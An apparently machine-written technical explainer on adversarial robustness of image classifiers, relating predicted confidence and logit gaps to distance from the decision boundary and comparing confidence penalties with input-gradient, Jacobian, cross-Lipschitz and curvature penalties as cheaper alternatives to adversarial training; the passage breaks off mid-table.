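# Confidence penalties and adversarial robustness: how predicted probability shapes alternatives to adversarial training

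## Classifier confidence, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input slightly to cause an error. Neural networks given only ordinary training have almost none. The best-established remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered inputs throughout, but this takes several times as much computation. Researchers have therefore proposed substitutes that need less computation. These use no adversarial inputs and instead add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Some of these penalties hold down the network's predicted probabilities. Others limit how fast the loss or the network's raw scores change as the input changes. Predicted probability plays a different role in each kind.

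### From scores to probabilities

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and computes one raw score for each class. This raw score is the class's logit, z, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Confidence, p, means the probability of the correct class, here 0.844. Many papers instead use the word for the probability of the predicted class, which is the same number whenever the prediction is right. The logit gap is the correct class's logit minus another class's, so it is 2 for dog and 3 for truck. With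 only two classes, the gap and confidence determine each other, since the gap equals log(p/(1 − p)).

Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one labelled example is −log p. The cat picture has a loss of 0.170. No finite set of logits brings the loss to zero, so training can go on widening logit gaps long after the network classifies every training image correctly. However, as the correct class's logit rises, the loss falls at a rate of only 1 − p, which is 0.156 for the cat picture and approaches zero as p approaches 1.

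The temperature, T, is a number that divides all logits before softmax. At T = 2 the cat's probability drops to 0.629 and the loss rises to 0.464; at T = 0.5 the probability is 0.980 and the loss 0.021. Changing the temperature doesn't change which class has the largest logit, for this or any other input, so it alters the probabilities without moving the boundaries between the classes.

Practitioners often choose a temperature after training to improve calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8, the prediction is correct about 80% of the time. Calibration describes averages over many inputs, so a well-calibrated model may still have no adversarial robustness.

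### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input that the model misclassifies even though it is very close to one the model classifies correctly. The perturbation δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Two common measures of its size are the l2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of δ, and the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. A threat model specifies the norm, a limit ε on its size, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute gradients through it, whereas a black-box attacker has to work from the network's outputs or a substitute network.

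The l∞ and l2 norms allow different kinds of perturbation. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and the usual l∞ limit for it is 8/255, or eight steps of brightness out of 255. An attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image by that much, which produces a perturbation with an l2 length of 1.74. The usual l2 limit on the same images is 0.5, which rules out that perturbation but would let the attacker change a single value by half its range.

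Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, describe two forms of the attacker's problem. The attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, which measures how far the input is from an error. Or the attacker can fix a limit ε on the perturbation's size and look for the perturbation within that limit that maximizes the loss. Most benchmarks use the fixed-ε form and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a specified attack and limit. This figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss perturbations that cause errors.

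The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the l∞ limit would raise it more. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually from a random starting point, and clips the result back inside the limit after each step. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) used a close relative of PGD with 20 white-box steps, each of size 0.15ε in most experiments.

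Both methods normally increase the cross-entropy loss. The Carlini–Wagner margin loss instead uses the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest logit among the other classes, which the attacker tries to push below zero. This loss does not use softmax, so its gradient does not shrink as p nears 1. The choice of loss can change how robust a model appears. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) reports attacks on an ordinarily trained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an l∞ limit of 0.3. The network kept 7.05% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy and 0.23% when it used logits. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were almost the same, at 95.25% and 95.41%.

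AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an input as robust only if it survives all of them. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), two of the four are versions of PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a ratio of logit differences, which temperature does not affect. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified input. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it offers some protection against gradient masking, in which attacks fail because they lack a useful gradient even though adversarial examples exist nearby. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models. The full ensemble is not always necessary, however. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing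 Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that plain PGD typically came within 1% of the robust accuracy measured by RobustBench's ensemble.

### Adversarial training and its price

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

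Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation of each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a deep network of useful size, so PGD is used to approximate the solution. Madry and colleagues defended this approximation by restarting PGD from random points, which often led to solutions of comparable quality. They also found that a network needs more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, which adds to the computation required.

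Most of the computation in adversarial training comes from the inner loop. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass through the network, to compute the output, and one backward pass, to compute gradients. Training with ten-step PGD takes 11 of each, according to *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training. The PGD steps cannot run in parallel because, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out, each one needs the perturbation from the step before. Shafahi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that adversarial training with strong attacks might take 10 to 100 times as long as standard training.

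An obvious way to speed up adversarial training is to use FGSM examples, which take a single step to generate. This carries a risk of catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy suddenly collapses to near zero during training while accuracy on unaltered images stays high. Much of the work on fast adversarial training tries to prevent this, with fair success. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods. PGD training with weight averaging (a running average of the parameters) took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and reached 37.28%. NuAT, a single-step method that also penalises inconsistent predictions around each input, took 2,937 seconds and reached 50.10%. A penalty proposed as a faster alternative to adversarial training therefore has to compete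 with better methods than it did in 2019.

Results have improved a good deal, at least on CIFAR-10. On RobustBench, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% after AutoAttack at 8/255. The entry for Madry and colleagues' method reaches 44.04%, and the best entry reaches 73.71%. The table below gives the leading figures for three datasets under l∞ limits. The figures for the robust CIFAR models come from RobustBench. The ImageNet row and the last column come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones.

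| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high because it comes from a model with an added component, MeanSparse. On CIFAR-10, an attack tailored to MeanSparse cut a similar model's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. Still, the general level seems right, since *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for an adversarially trained network without MeanSparse, on a sample of 1,000 images.

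The robust models in the table do worse on unaltered images partly because their architectures are weaker. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 leader, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using 300 million synthetic images. They predict that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% with further scaling, and estimate that human accuracy levels off near the same figure because some of the attacked images no longer match their original labels.

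### Two cheaper families of penalty

A penalty is an extra term added to the training loss L. Training then minimises L + λR, where R measures something undesirable and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In one family, R depends on the network's output. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 1. It effectively belongs to this family, although in practice it changes the training labels instead of adding a separate term. Entropy penalties favour a more even spread of probability over the classes, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. All of these are confidence penalties, and they add almost no computation because the network computes its output anyway.

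The other family penalises sensitivity to the input. The input-gradient penalty acts on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the Jacobian penalty on the gradients of the logits, and the curvature penalty on the second derivatives of the loss. These penalties need some extra differentiation at each training step, but no long sequence of attack steps. The rationale is that if the loss or the logits hardly change near an image, a small perturbation can do little to change the prediction.

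The case for confidence penalties began with an observation about adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues found that it narrowed the logit gap between the correct class and its rivals, although one might expect a robust network to have a wide gap. They then tried to narrow the gap directly, using label smoothing or logit squeezing and adding random noise to the training images. They reported about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box iterative attacks, against about 47% for adversarial training.

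The input-gradient penalty, the most common sensitivity penalty, has the opposite effect on confidence. The cross-entropy loss flattens as p approaches 1, so a network can reduce its input gradient by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues therefore conclude that the penalty encourages high-confidence predictions. They too count it among the methods that improve robustness.

So researchers have reported gains from training that lowers confidence and from training that raises it. Confidence alone cannot explain both results, and the temperature example suggests it need not explain either, because dividing the logits by a constant can raise or lower p but leaves every adversarial example in place. Either the penalties also change something else about the network, or some of the reported gains arose because attacks missed existing adversarial examples.

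## How confidence relates to the distance from the decision boundary

The distance from an image to the nearest error depends on the logit gap and on how quickly that gap changes with the input. In a two-class network whose logits are linear near the input, the distance is exactly the gap divided by its rate of change. A penalty that lowers or raises confidence therefore affects robustness only if it changes this ratio.

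### The exact distance for two classes

Let g be the logit gap at an input x that the network classifies correctly, so that g is positive. Each logit has a gradient with respect to the input, which lists how fast the logit rises as each pixel value rises. Let w be the correct class's gradient minus the rival's. If both logits are linear near x, a perturbation δ changes the gap from g to

g + w · δ

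The decision changes where this sum reaches zero. Among perturbations of a given l2 length, the one that points directly against w lowers the gap most, and it lowers the gap by its own length times the length of w. The length of w is the gradient gap, ν. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length g/ν, and no shorter one will work. Since g equals log(p/(1 − p)) when there are two classes,

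distance = log(p/(1 − p)) / ν

This is the usual formula for the distance from a point to a plane. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, gave it for linear classifiers and used it to build an attack. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) uses it to estimate whether rounding a network's weights to save memory could push the boundary past a given input.

At a fixed ν, the distance from the decision boundary increases with confidence. It is 0.85/ν at p = 0.7, 2.20/ν at p = 0.9, 4.60/ν at p = 0.99 and 6.91/ν at p = 0.999, so each additional nine in p adds about 2.3/ν. But in a network, p rarely changes without ν changing too, because both depend on the same logits.

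### Scaling the logits changes confidence but not distance

Doubling all the weights and biases in a network's final layer doubles every logit and every logit gradient. The logit gap and ν therefore both double, and their ratio stays the same.

An input with p = 0.9 and ν = 4 has a logit gap of log 9, or 2.197, so its distance from the decision boundary is 2.197/4 = 0.549. Doubling the logits raises the gap to 4.394, p to 0.988 and ν to 8, but the distance is still 0.549. The table shows two other scalings of the same network.

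| Logits multiplied by | p | ν | Distance to boundary | Norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 2 | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 4 | 0.549 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 8 | 0.549 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 16 | 0.549 | 0.002 |

The last column gives the norm of the loss gradient, which is (1 − p)ν by the chain rule. Cross-entropy falls at a rate of 1 − p as the logit gap grows, and the gap changes with the input at a rate of up to ν. Doubling the logits cuts the norm to about a quarter, from 0.40 to 0.098, because 1 − p shrinks much faster than ν grows. The nearest adversarial example stays where it was, so the loss gradient alone would wrongly suggest that the network had become far less sensitive to its input.

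Temperature scaling does not change an input's distance from the decision boundary, even in a nonlinear network, because every input keeps its predicted class. Accuracy therefore stays the same too, which *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes as a defining characteristic of the method.

### A second-order estimate and its error at high confidence

Guo and colleagues estimate the distance from the loss instead of the logits. With two classes, the network makes an error when the correct class's probability p falls below 0.5, which means the loss exceeds log 2. They approximate the loss around x by a quadratic, using its gradient and second derivatives, and look for the smallest perturbation that raises the quadratic to log 2. The second derivatives matter even where the logits are linear, because the softmax and logarithm make the loss curved.

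Their starting point is a theorem from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, which gives an upper and a lower bound on the length of this perturbation. The bounds coincide when the loss gradient points along the direction in which the loss curves most. On CIFAR-10, the 2018 paper measured this alignment on a scale from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. In a two-class network with locally linear logits the alignment is perfect, as Guo and colleagues show, because the gradient and the curvature both lie along w. The gradient has norm (1 − p)ν and the curvature is p(1 − p)ν². Putting these into the theorem gives a single expression:

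estimated distance = (1/(pν)) × (√(1 + 2pξ/(1 − p)) − 1), where ξ = log 2 + log p

Here ξ is how much the loss must rise before the network makes an error. Because ξ depends only on p, the estimate depends only on p and ν. Guo and colleagues plot the expression at fixed values of ν and conclude that higher confidence generally means lower vulnerability.

The exact formula has the same two ingredients and supports the same conclusion about the direction of the effect, but it gives a different size. The figures below come from putting values of p into both formulas, not from Guo and colleagues' paper.

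| p | Second-order estimate | Exact distance | Estimate divided by exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86/ν | 0.85/ν | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 2.67/ν | 2.20/ν | 1.22 |
| 0.99 | 10.8/ν | 4.6/ν | 2.35 |
| 0.999 | 36.2/ν | 6.9/ν | 5.25 |

The estimate is good at moderate confidence and poor at high confidence. As an input moves towards the boundary, p falls to 0.5 and the curvature of the loss rises to 0.25ν². At p = 0.99, the curvature is only 0.0099ν², about a twenty-fifth of that. The quadratic keeps its starting curvature, so it rises too slowly and reaches log 2 too far away. This happens at every p above 0.5, so the estimate is always too large. Guo and colleagues say that their result gives rise to a formal guarantee of l2 robustness for piecewise linear networks, but a guarantee would have to be no larger than the true distance.

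Rescaling the logits also changes the estimate, even though it doesn't move the decision boundary. In the example with p = 0.9 and ν = 4, doubling the logits raises the estimate from 0.67 to 1.21, while the true distance stays at 0.549. The formula therefore overstates how much robustness a network gains from extreme confidence.

An appendix to the same paper comes close to the exact answer. It expresses p as a function of γν, where γ is the length of x in the direction of w. The networks in the analysis have no bias terms, so γν is the logit gap and γ is the exact distance. Guo and colleagues also give an l∞ version of their estimate, which replaces ν with the l1 norm of w (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) and overstates the distance by the same factor.

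### More than two classes

With many classes and locally linear logits, each rival class j has its own logit gap gⱼ and gradient gap νⱼ. The distance to an error is the smallest of the ratios gⱼ/νⱼ, so the nearest boundary may not belong to the second most probable class. The cat picture described earlier had a logit gap of 2 for dog and 3 for truck. If the gradient gaps were 4 and 10, the distances would be 0.5 and 0.3. The easiest error to cause would then be "truck", even though the network gives it a probability of 0.042, lower than that of "dog".

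With more than two classes, predictions with the same confidence can have different logit gaps. At p = 0.9 with ten classes, the gap to the strongest rival is 2.20 if that rival has all the remaining probability, and 4.39 if the nine rivals share it equally. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a three-class example in which changing the temperature reverses which of two inputs has the more confident prediction. Their predicted classes have probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. Changing the temperature doesn't move either input relative to any boundary, so the more confident prediction is the one farther from an error at no more than one of these temperatures. This reversal can't happen with two classes, because confidence then depends only on the gap, and temperature divides every gap by the same number.

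Guo and colleagues extend their estimate to K classes in the form of lower bounds. The simpler one is

(1/(p‖J‖)) × (√(1 + pξ/(1 − p)) − 1), where ξ = log K + log p

and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the logits' derivatives with respect to the input. The other bound combines ‖J‖ with an average of the squared gradient gaps over pairs of classes, and Guo and colleagues could not determine which of the two is tighter.

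Both bounds treat a loss of log K as the threshold for an error, but an error can occur at a much lower loss. At log K, the probability of the correct class has fallen to 1/K. If a ten-class network gives the correct class 0.4 and a rival 0.6, the prediction is already wrong, although the loss is only 0.92, compared with log 10, or 2.30. The bounds apply to the distance at which the quadratic reaches log K, which can be much greater than the distance to the nearest error.

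The supposed lower bound can be more than twice the true distance. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class probability 0.9 and one rival almost all of the remaining 0.1. Suppose also that the gradients of those two logits are equal and opposite, and that the other eight logits are constant and very low. The true distance is then 1.55/‖J‖, but the supposed bound is 3.95/‖J‖. Guo and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 is therefore evidence that confidence and gradients still matter with many classes, but it can't certify that an input is safe.

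Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had already proved a lower bound that does hold for the true distance. It needs differentiable logits but no linearity. Choose a radius R around x, and let Mⱼ be the largest gradient gap between the predicted class and class j at any point within that radius. Then no perturbation shorter than

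min(R, smallest gⱼ/Mⱼ)

can change the decision. The proof follows the logit gap along the straight line from x to the perturbed input. The gap starts at gⱼ and cannot fall by more than Mⱼ per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero before gⱼ/Mⱼ. One is free to pick the R that gives the largest guarantee.

In the two-class example, g is 2.197 and the gradient gap at x is 4. If the gradient gap reaches a maximum of 6 within a radius of 0.5, the guaranteed distance is 2.197/6 = 0.366 instead of 2.197/4 = 0.549. For a linear classifier, the gradient gap is the same everywhere and the bound is exact. Rescaling the logits does not change the bound.

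Hein and Andriushchenko call Mⱼ the local cross-Lipschitz constant, a name that Guo and colleagues use for ν. Mⱼ is difficult to compute, but Hein and Andriushchenko derived bounds on it for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer. Their values were up to eight times smaller than those from constants that must hold over the whole input space. Certified radii are based on similar reasoning. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) explains that they are calculated by dividing a logit margin by a Lipschitz constant L.

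### The l∞ version and how well it predicts accuracy

Under an l∞ limit of ε, the best attack on a linear gap changes every pixel value by the full ε, in whichever direction lowers the gap. The gap then falls by ε times the l1 norm of w, so the smallest l∞ perturbation that reaches the boundary with a given rival is

ε_L = logit gap / ‖w‖₁

Shafahi and colleagues used this formula to predict robust accuracy. They computed ε_L for each test image and counted the image as robust if ε_L exceeded the limit. They then compared the predictions with the accuracy under actual attacks.

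| Network and l∞ limit | Predicted | Observed, attack on cross-entropy | Observed, attack on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

The close agreement in the last row is unsurprising, because the observed figures there come from FGSM, which relies on the same linear approximation as the formula. Against 20 steps of PGD, a stronger attack, the same network kept only 45.84% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy and 46.90% when it used logits. The formula overestimates accuracy against PGD by about eight or nine points.

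For the adversarially trained MNIST network, the formula errs heavily in the other direction. Shafahi and colleagues call it a good ballpark approximation on MNIST even after adversarial training, which is hard to reconcile with a shortfall of more than 38 points. A limit of 0.3 is nearly a third of the full brightness range, so the gradients can change a lot between the original image and the perturbed one. The formula also ignores that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. An attacker can't darken a black pixel, and most of an MNIST image is black, which probably explains some of the shortfall too.

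The formula helps explain why adversarial training can narrow the logit gap and still improve robustness. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a network can increase ε_L by widening the logit gap or by shrinking the logit gradients. It can also align the gradients, so that any perturbation that lowers the correct logit also lowers the competing logits. They measured both parts of the ratio on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training reduced the gradient gap far more than the logit gap, so the distance to the decision boundary grew even though confidence fell.

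If the gradient gap were similar for all images, the logit gap alone could rank them by distance. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested this ranking on 32 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each test image, they measured the gap between the two largest logits and used the FAB attack to estimate the l∞ distance to the boundary. Kendall's rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was at least 0.68 in all but two networks. At a correlation of 0.75, which is typical of the CIFAR-10 networks, the logit gap puts about 87% of image pairs in the right order. At 0.28, it orders 64% correctly, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) also reports a correlation of 0.68 between the logit gap and adversarial robustness.

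The two exceptions in Ngnawé and colleagues' study both came from methods that train the network to maximise the distance in input space. One of them had 63.89% robust accuracy, among the highest in the study, but a correlation of only 0.43. A CIFAR-100 network with only 18.95% robust accuracy had a correlation of 0.83. The logit gap can therefore often identify the more fragile images within one network, but a higher correlation does not mean that the network is more robust. The size of the gap also can't be compared between networks, because doubling all of a network's logits doubles its gaps without moving a boundary.

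### Where local linearity breaks down

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks divide the input space into many flat-sided regions. The logits are exactly linear within each region, and their gradients change abruptly where regions meet.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, worked out when the linear formula is exact for these networks. They compare the formula's distance with the distance from x to the edge of the linear region containing x. If the formula's distance is smaller, it is the true distance to an error, because the network is linear throughout the ball of that radius around x. If the edge is closer, we know only that no error lies nearer than the edge, and the true distance may be larger or smaller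 than the formula's value.

In ordinarily trained networks, the regions are too small for this test to give a useful guarantee. Croce and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes both the region's edges and the decision boundaries away from each training image. In the resulting networks, they could compute the exact distance for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset.

Attacks regularly cross these edges. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method that finds every point on the line between two inputs where a network switches from one linear piece to another. They found that images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions. The networks were also less linear in the FGSM direction, where the formula relies most on linearity, than in random directions.

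The approximation can still be accurate across many edges if the gradients change little at each one. Comparing FGSM with PGD gives a rough idea of how much they change, since PGD's extra steps would gain nothing against a two-class network that was linear throughout the allowed range. In their 2018 paper on curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with an l∞ limit of 4/255. An ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy after FGSM and 0.2% after 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. They attribute the smaller difference to the reduced curvature of the loss. The linear formula should therefore be more reliable for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, at least at small limits.

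Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' DeepFool attack handles the remaining curvature by applying the formula repeatedly. It computes the distance to each boundary as if the network were linear, moves the input to the nearest one, recomputes the gradients there, and continues until the predicted class changes. Its perturbations were on average about a fifth as large as those from FGSM. DeepFool does not always find the smallest perturbation, so its result is an upper bound on the distance, whereas Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem gives a lower bound.

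## Penalties on sensitivity to the input, and how each depends on confidence

The distance to the decision boundary is roughly the logit gap divided by the gradient gap ν, so a penalty that lowers ν should make a network more robust, as long as the logit gap doesn't shrink just as fast. Researchers have proposed four such penalties. The Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties act on the logits alone, while the input-gradient and curvature penalties act on the loss, so their size also depends on the predicted probability p.

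### The four penalties

The input-gradient penalty is the oldest. It adds the squared norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, so that training minimises

L + λ‖∇ₓL‖²

Drucker and LeCun introduced this penalty in 1991 under the name double backpropagation. Each training step backpropagates once to find how the loss changes with the input, and again to find how that gradient changes with the network's parameters. They wanted better accuracy on new data, not robustness to attacks. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, recount that Drucker and LeCun had to work out the derivatives by hand, which kept their networks small. Several groups, including Varga and colleagues, later rediscovered the idea independently.

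In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) replaced Drucker and LeCun's quadratic loss with cross-entropy and tested the penalty as a defence. The penalty slightly more than doubled the time per training batch, while adversarial training with single-step FGSM examples roughly tripled it.

The Jacobian penalty is μ², the sum of the squared entries of the matrix J, whose rows are the gradients of the logits with respect to the input. Sokolić and colleagues had penalised the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities to improve accuracy on new data. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Jacobian of the logits instead, to improve robustness. They applied the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. Their justification is that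 no gradient gap can exceed √2 μ, so to first order the distance to an error is at least the smallest logit gap divided by √2 μ.

Computing μ² exactly takes one backward pass per class. Varga and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each logit by a random number, adding up the results and differentiating the sum once. The squared norm of that gradient equals μ² on average. In their tests on MNIST with 2,000 training images, accuracy was 97.79% with the random version and 97.76% with the exact one. *ROAD* (2026), a paper on training fast image generators, uses the same kind of estimate. In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) derived a method that cuts the computation for the exact version by up to a third in networks with piecewise linear activations.

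The cross-Lipschitz penalty comes from Hein and Andriushchenko. For K classes it is

Ω = (1/K²) Σ ‖∇zₗ − ∇zₘ‖²

summed over all ordered pairs of classes l and m, and averaged over the training examples. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it leaves Ω unchanged too. It generally does change μ².

The curvature penalty acts on the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began with the sum of H's squared eigenvalues, which would take far too long to compute exactly at every training step. Their method, CURE, instead measures how much the loss gradient changes over a short step:

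‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Here h is the length of the step and z is its direction, given by the signs of the loss gradient, scaled to unit length. They chose this direction because the loss tends to curve strongly along it. The penalty needs two backward passes, and they used it to fine-tune trained networks for 20 epochs.

CURE came close to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Against 20 steps of PGD with an l∞ limit of 8/255, a wide network fine-tuned with CURE had 41.4% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. The gap was larger for a smaller network, at 36.3% compared with 43.7%. On unaltered images, the wide network's accuracy was also lower with CURE, at 83.1% compared with 87.3%. The wide CURE network still had 41.1% accuracy after 100 steps of PGD and 44.5% under an attack that uses no gradients, so there was no obvious sign of gradient masking, but these results predate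 AutoAttack.

### How confidence enters with two classes

As before, assume two classes and locally linear logits. The first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logit gap g are −(1 − p) and p(1 − p). The loss gradient therefore has length (1 − p)ν, and the input-gradient penalty is the square of that length, (1 − p)²ν². The curvature penalty, taken as the largest eigenvalue of H, is p(1 − p)ν². The cross-Lipschitz penalty sums over four ordered pairs of classes. The two pairs that match a class with itself contribute nothing and the other two contribute ν² each, so dividing by K² = 4 gives ν²/2. Guo and colleagues give these forms and compare how each treats confidence.

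| Penalty | Two-class form | Multiple of ν² at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient | (1 − p)²ν² | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Curvature | p(1 − p)ν² | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | ν²/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jacobian | μ² | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more |

If two training examples have the same ν, the one at p = 0.6 contributes 1,600 times as much to the input-gradient penalty as the one at p = 0.99. The ratio is 24 for the curvature penalty and 1 for the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The input-gradient penalty therefore acts almost entirely on examples where p is well below 1. Once the network's predictions are confident on most examples, little of the penalty remains, however steep the logits are.

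Varga and colleagues found the input-gradient penalty harder to tune than the others they tried, and suggested that this was because it tends to vanish as the network fits the training set. The best weight λ for accuracy on their small MNIST training set was 50 for the input-gradient penalty and 0.03 for the randomly estimated Jacobian penalty. On CIFAR-10, the best weights were 1 and 0.003, respectively.

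Increasing the weight λ can compensate for small values of 1 − p, but it doesn't change the relative influence of the examples. Multiplying λ by 1,600 would give an example at p = 0.99 the influence that one at p = 0.6 had before, but it would also multiply the influence of the example at p = 0.6 by 1,600.

Guo and colleagues also point out that, at a fixed ν, the input-gradient and curvature penalties act like extra prediction losses, because both fall as p rises above 0.5. The input-gradient factor (1 − p)² falls fastest at low confidence, whereas the curvature factor p(1 − p) falls fastest near p = 1. They suggest that this steeper fall at high confidence gives the curvature penalty an advantage.

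The difference is smaller when measured against the logit gap, which is what the network changes. Near p = 1, a wider gap hardly raises p. Per unit of logit gap, the curvature factor falls fastest at p = 0.79, at a rate of 0.096. The rate is 0.072 at p = 0.9 and only 0.0097 at p = 0.99. The input-gradient factor falls at a rate of 0.018 at p = 0.9 and 0.0002 at p = 0.99. The pressure towards higher confidence weakens under both penalties, but at much higher confidence under the curvature penalty.

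These figures describe the largest eigenvalue of H. CURE squares the change in the gradient, so where the logits are linear its confidence factor is p²(1 − p)². At p = 0.99 this is 0.000098, almost the same as the input-gradient factor, although CURE also depends more strongly on ν. CURE's step can cross into another linear region of a ReLU network, and then the penalty also includes changes in the logit gradients. The two-class formula omits those changes because a ReLU network's logits have zero second derivatives almost everywhere. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), a paper on making classifiers less dependent on misleading features, uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU so that its own curvature term doesn't vanish.

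The same paper combines two ways of weighting the Jacobian. One part of its penalty depends on the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, and with cross-entropy this part shrinks as confidence rises. The other part penalises all the logit gradients equally, so confident examples still contribute to it.

### What happens when the network rescales its logits

Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves every decision boundary in place but changes all four penalties. The table shows this for the earlier example, an input with p = 0.9 and ν = 4, whose distance to the boundary is 0.549 whatever the constant. We assume that the two logit gradients are equal and opposite, so the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties are equal.

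| Logits multiplied by | p | Input-gradient penalty | Curvature penalty | Jacobian or cross-Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.634 | 0.134 | 0.232 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 2 |
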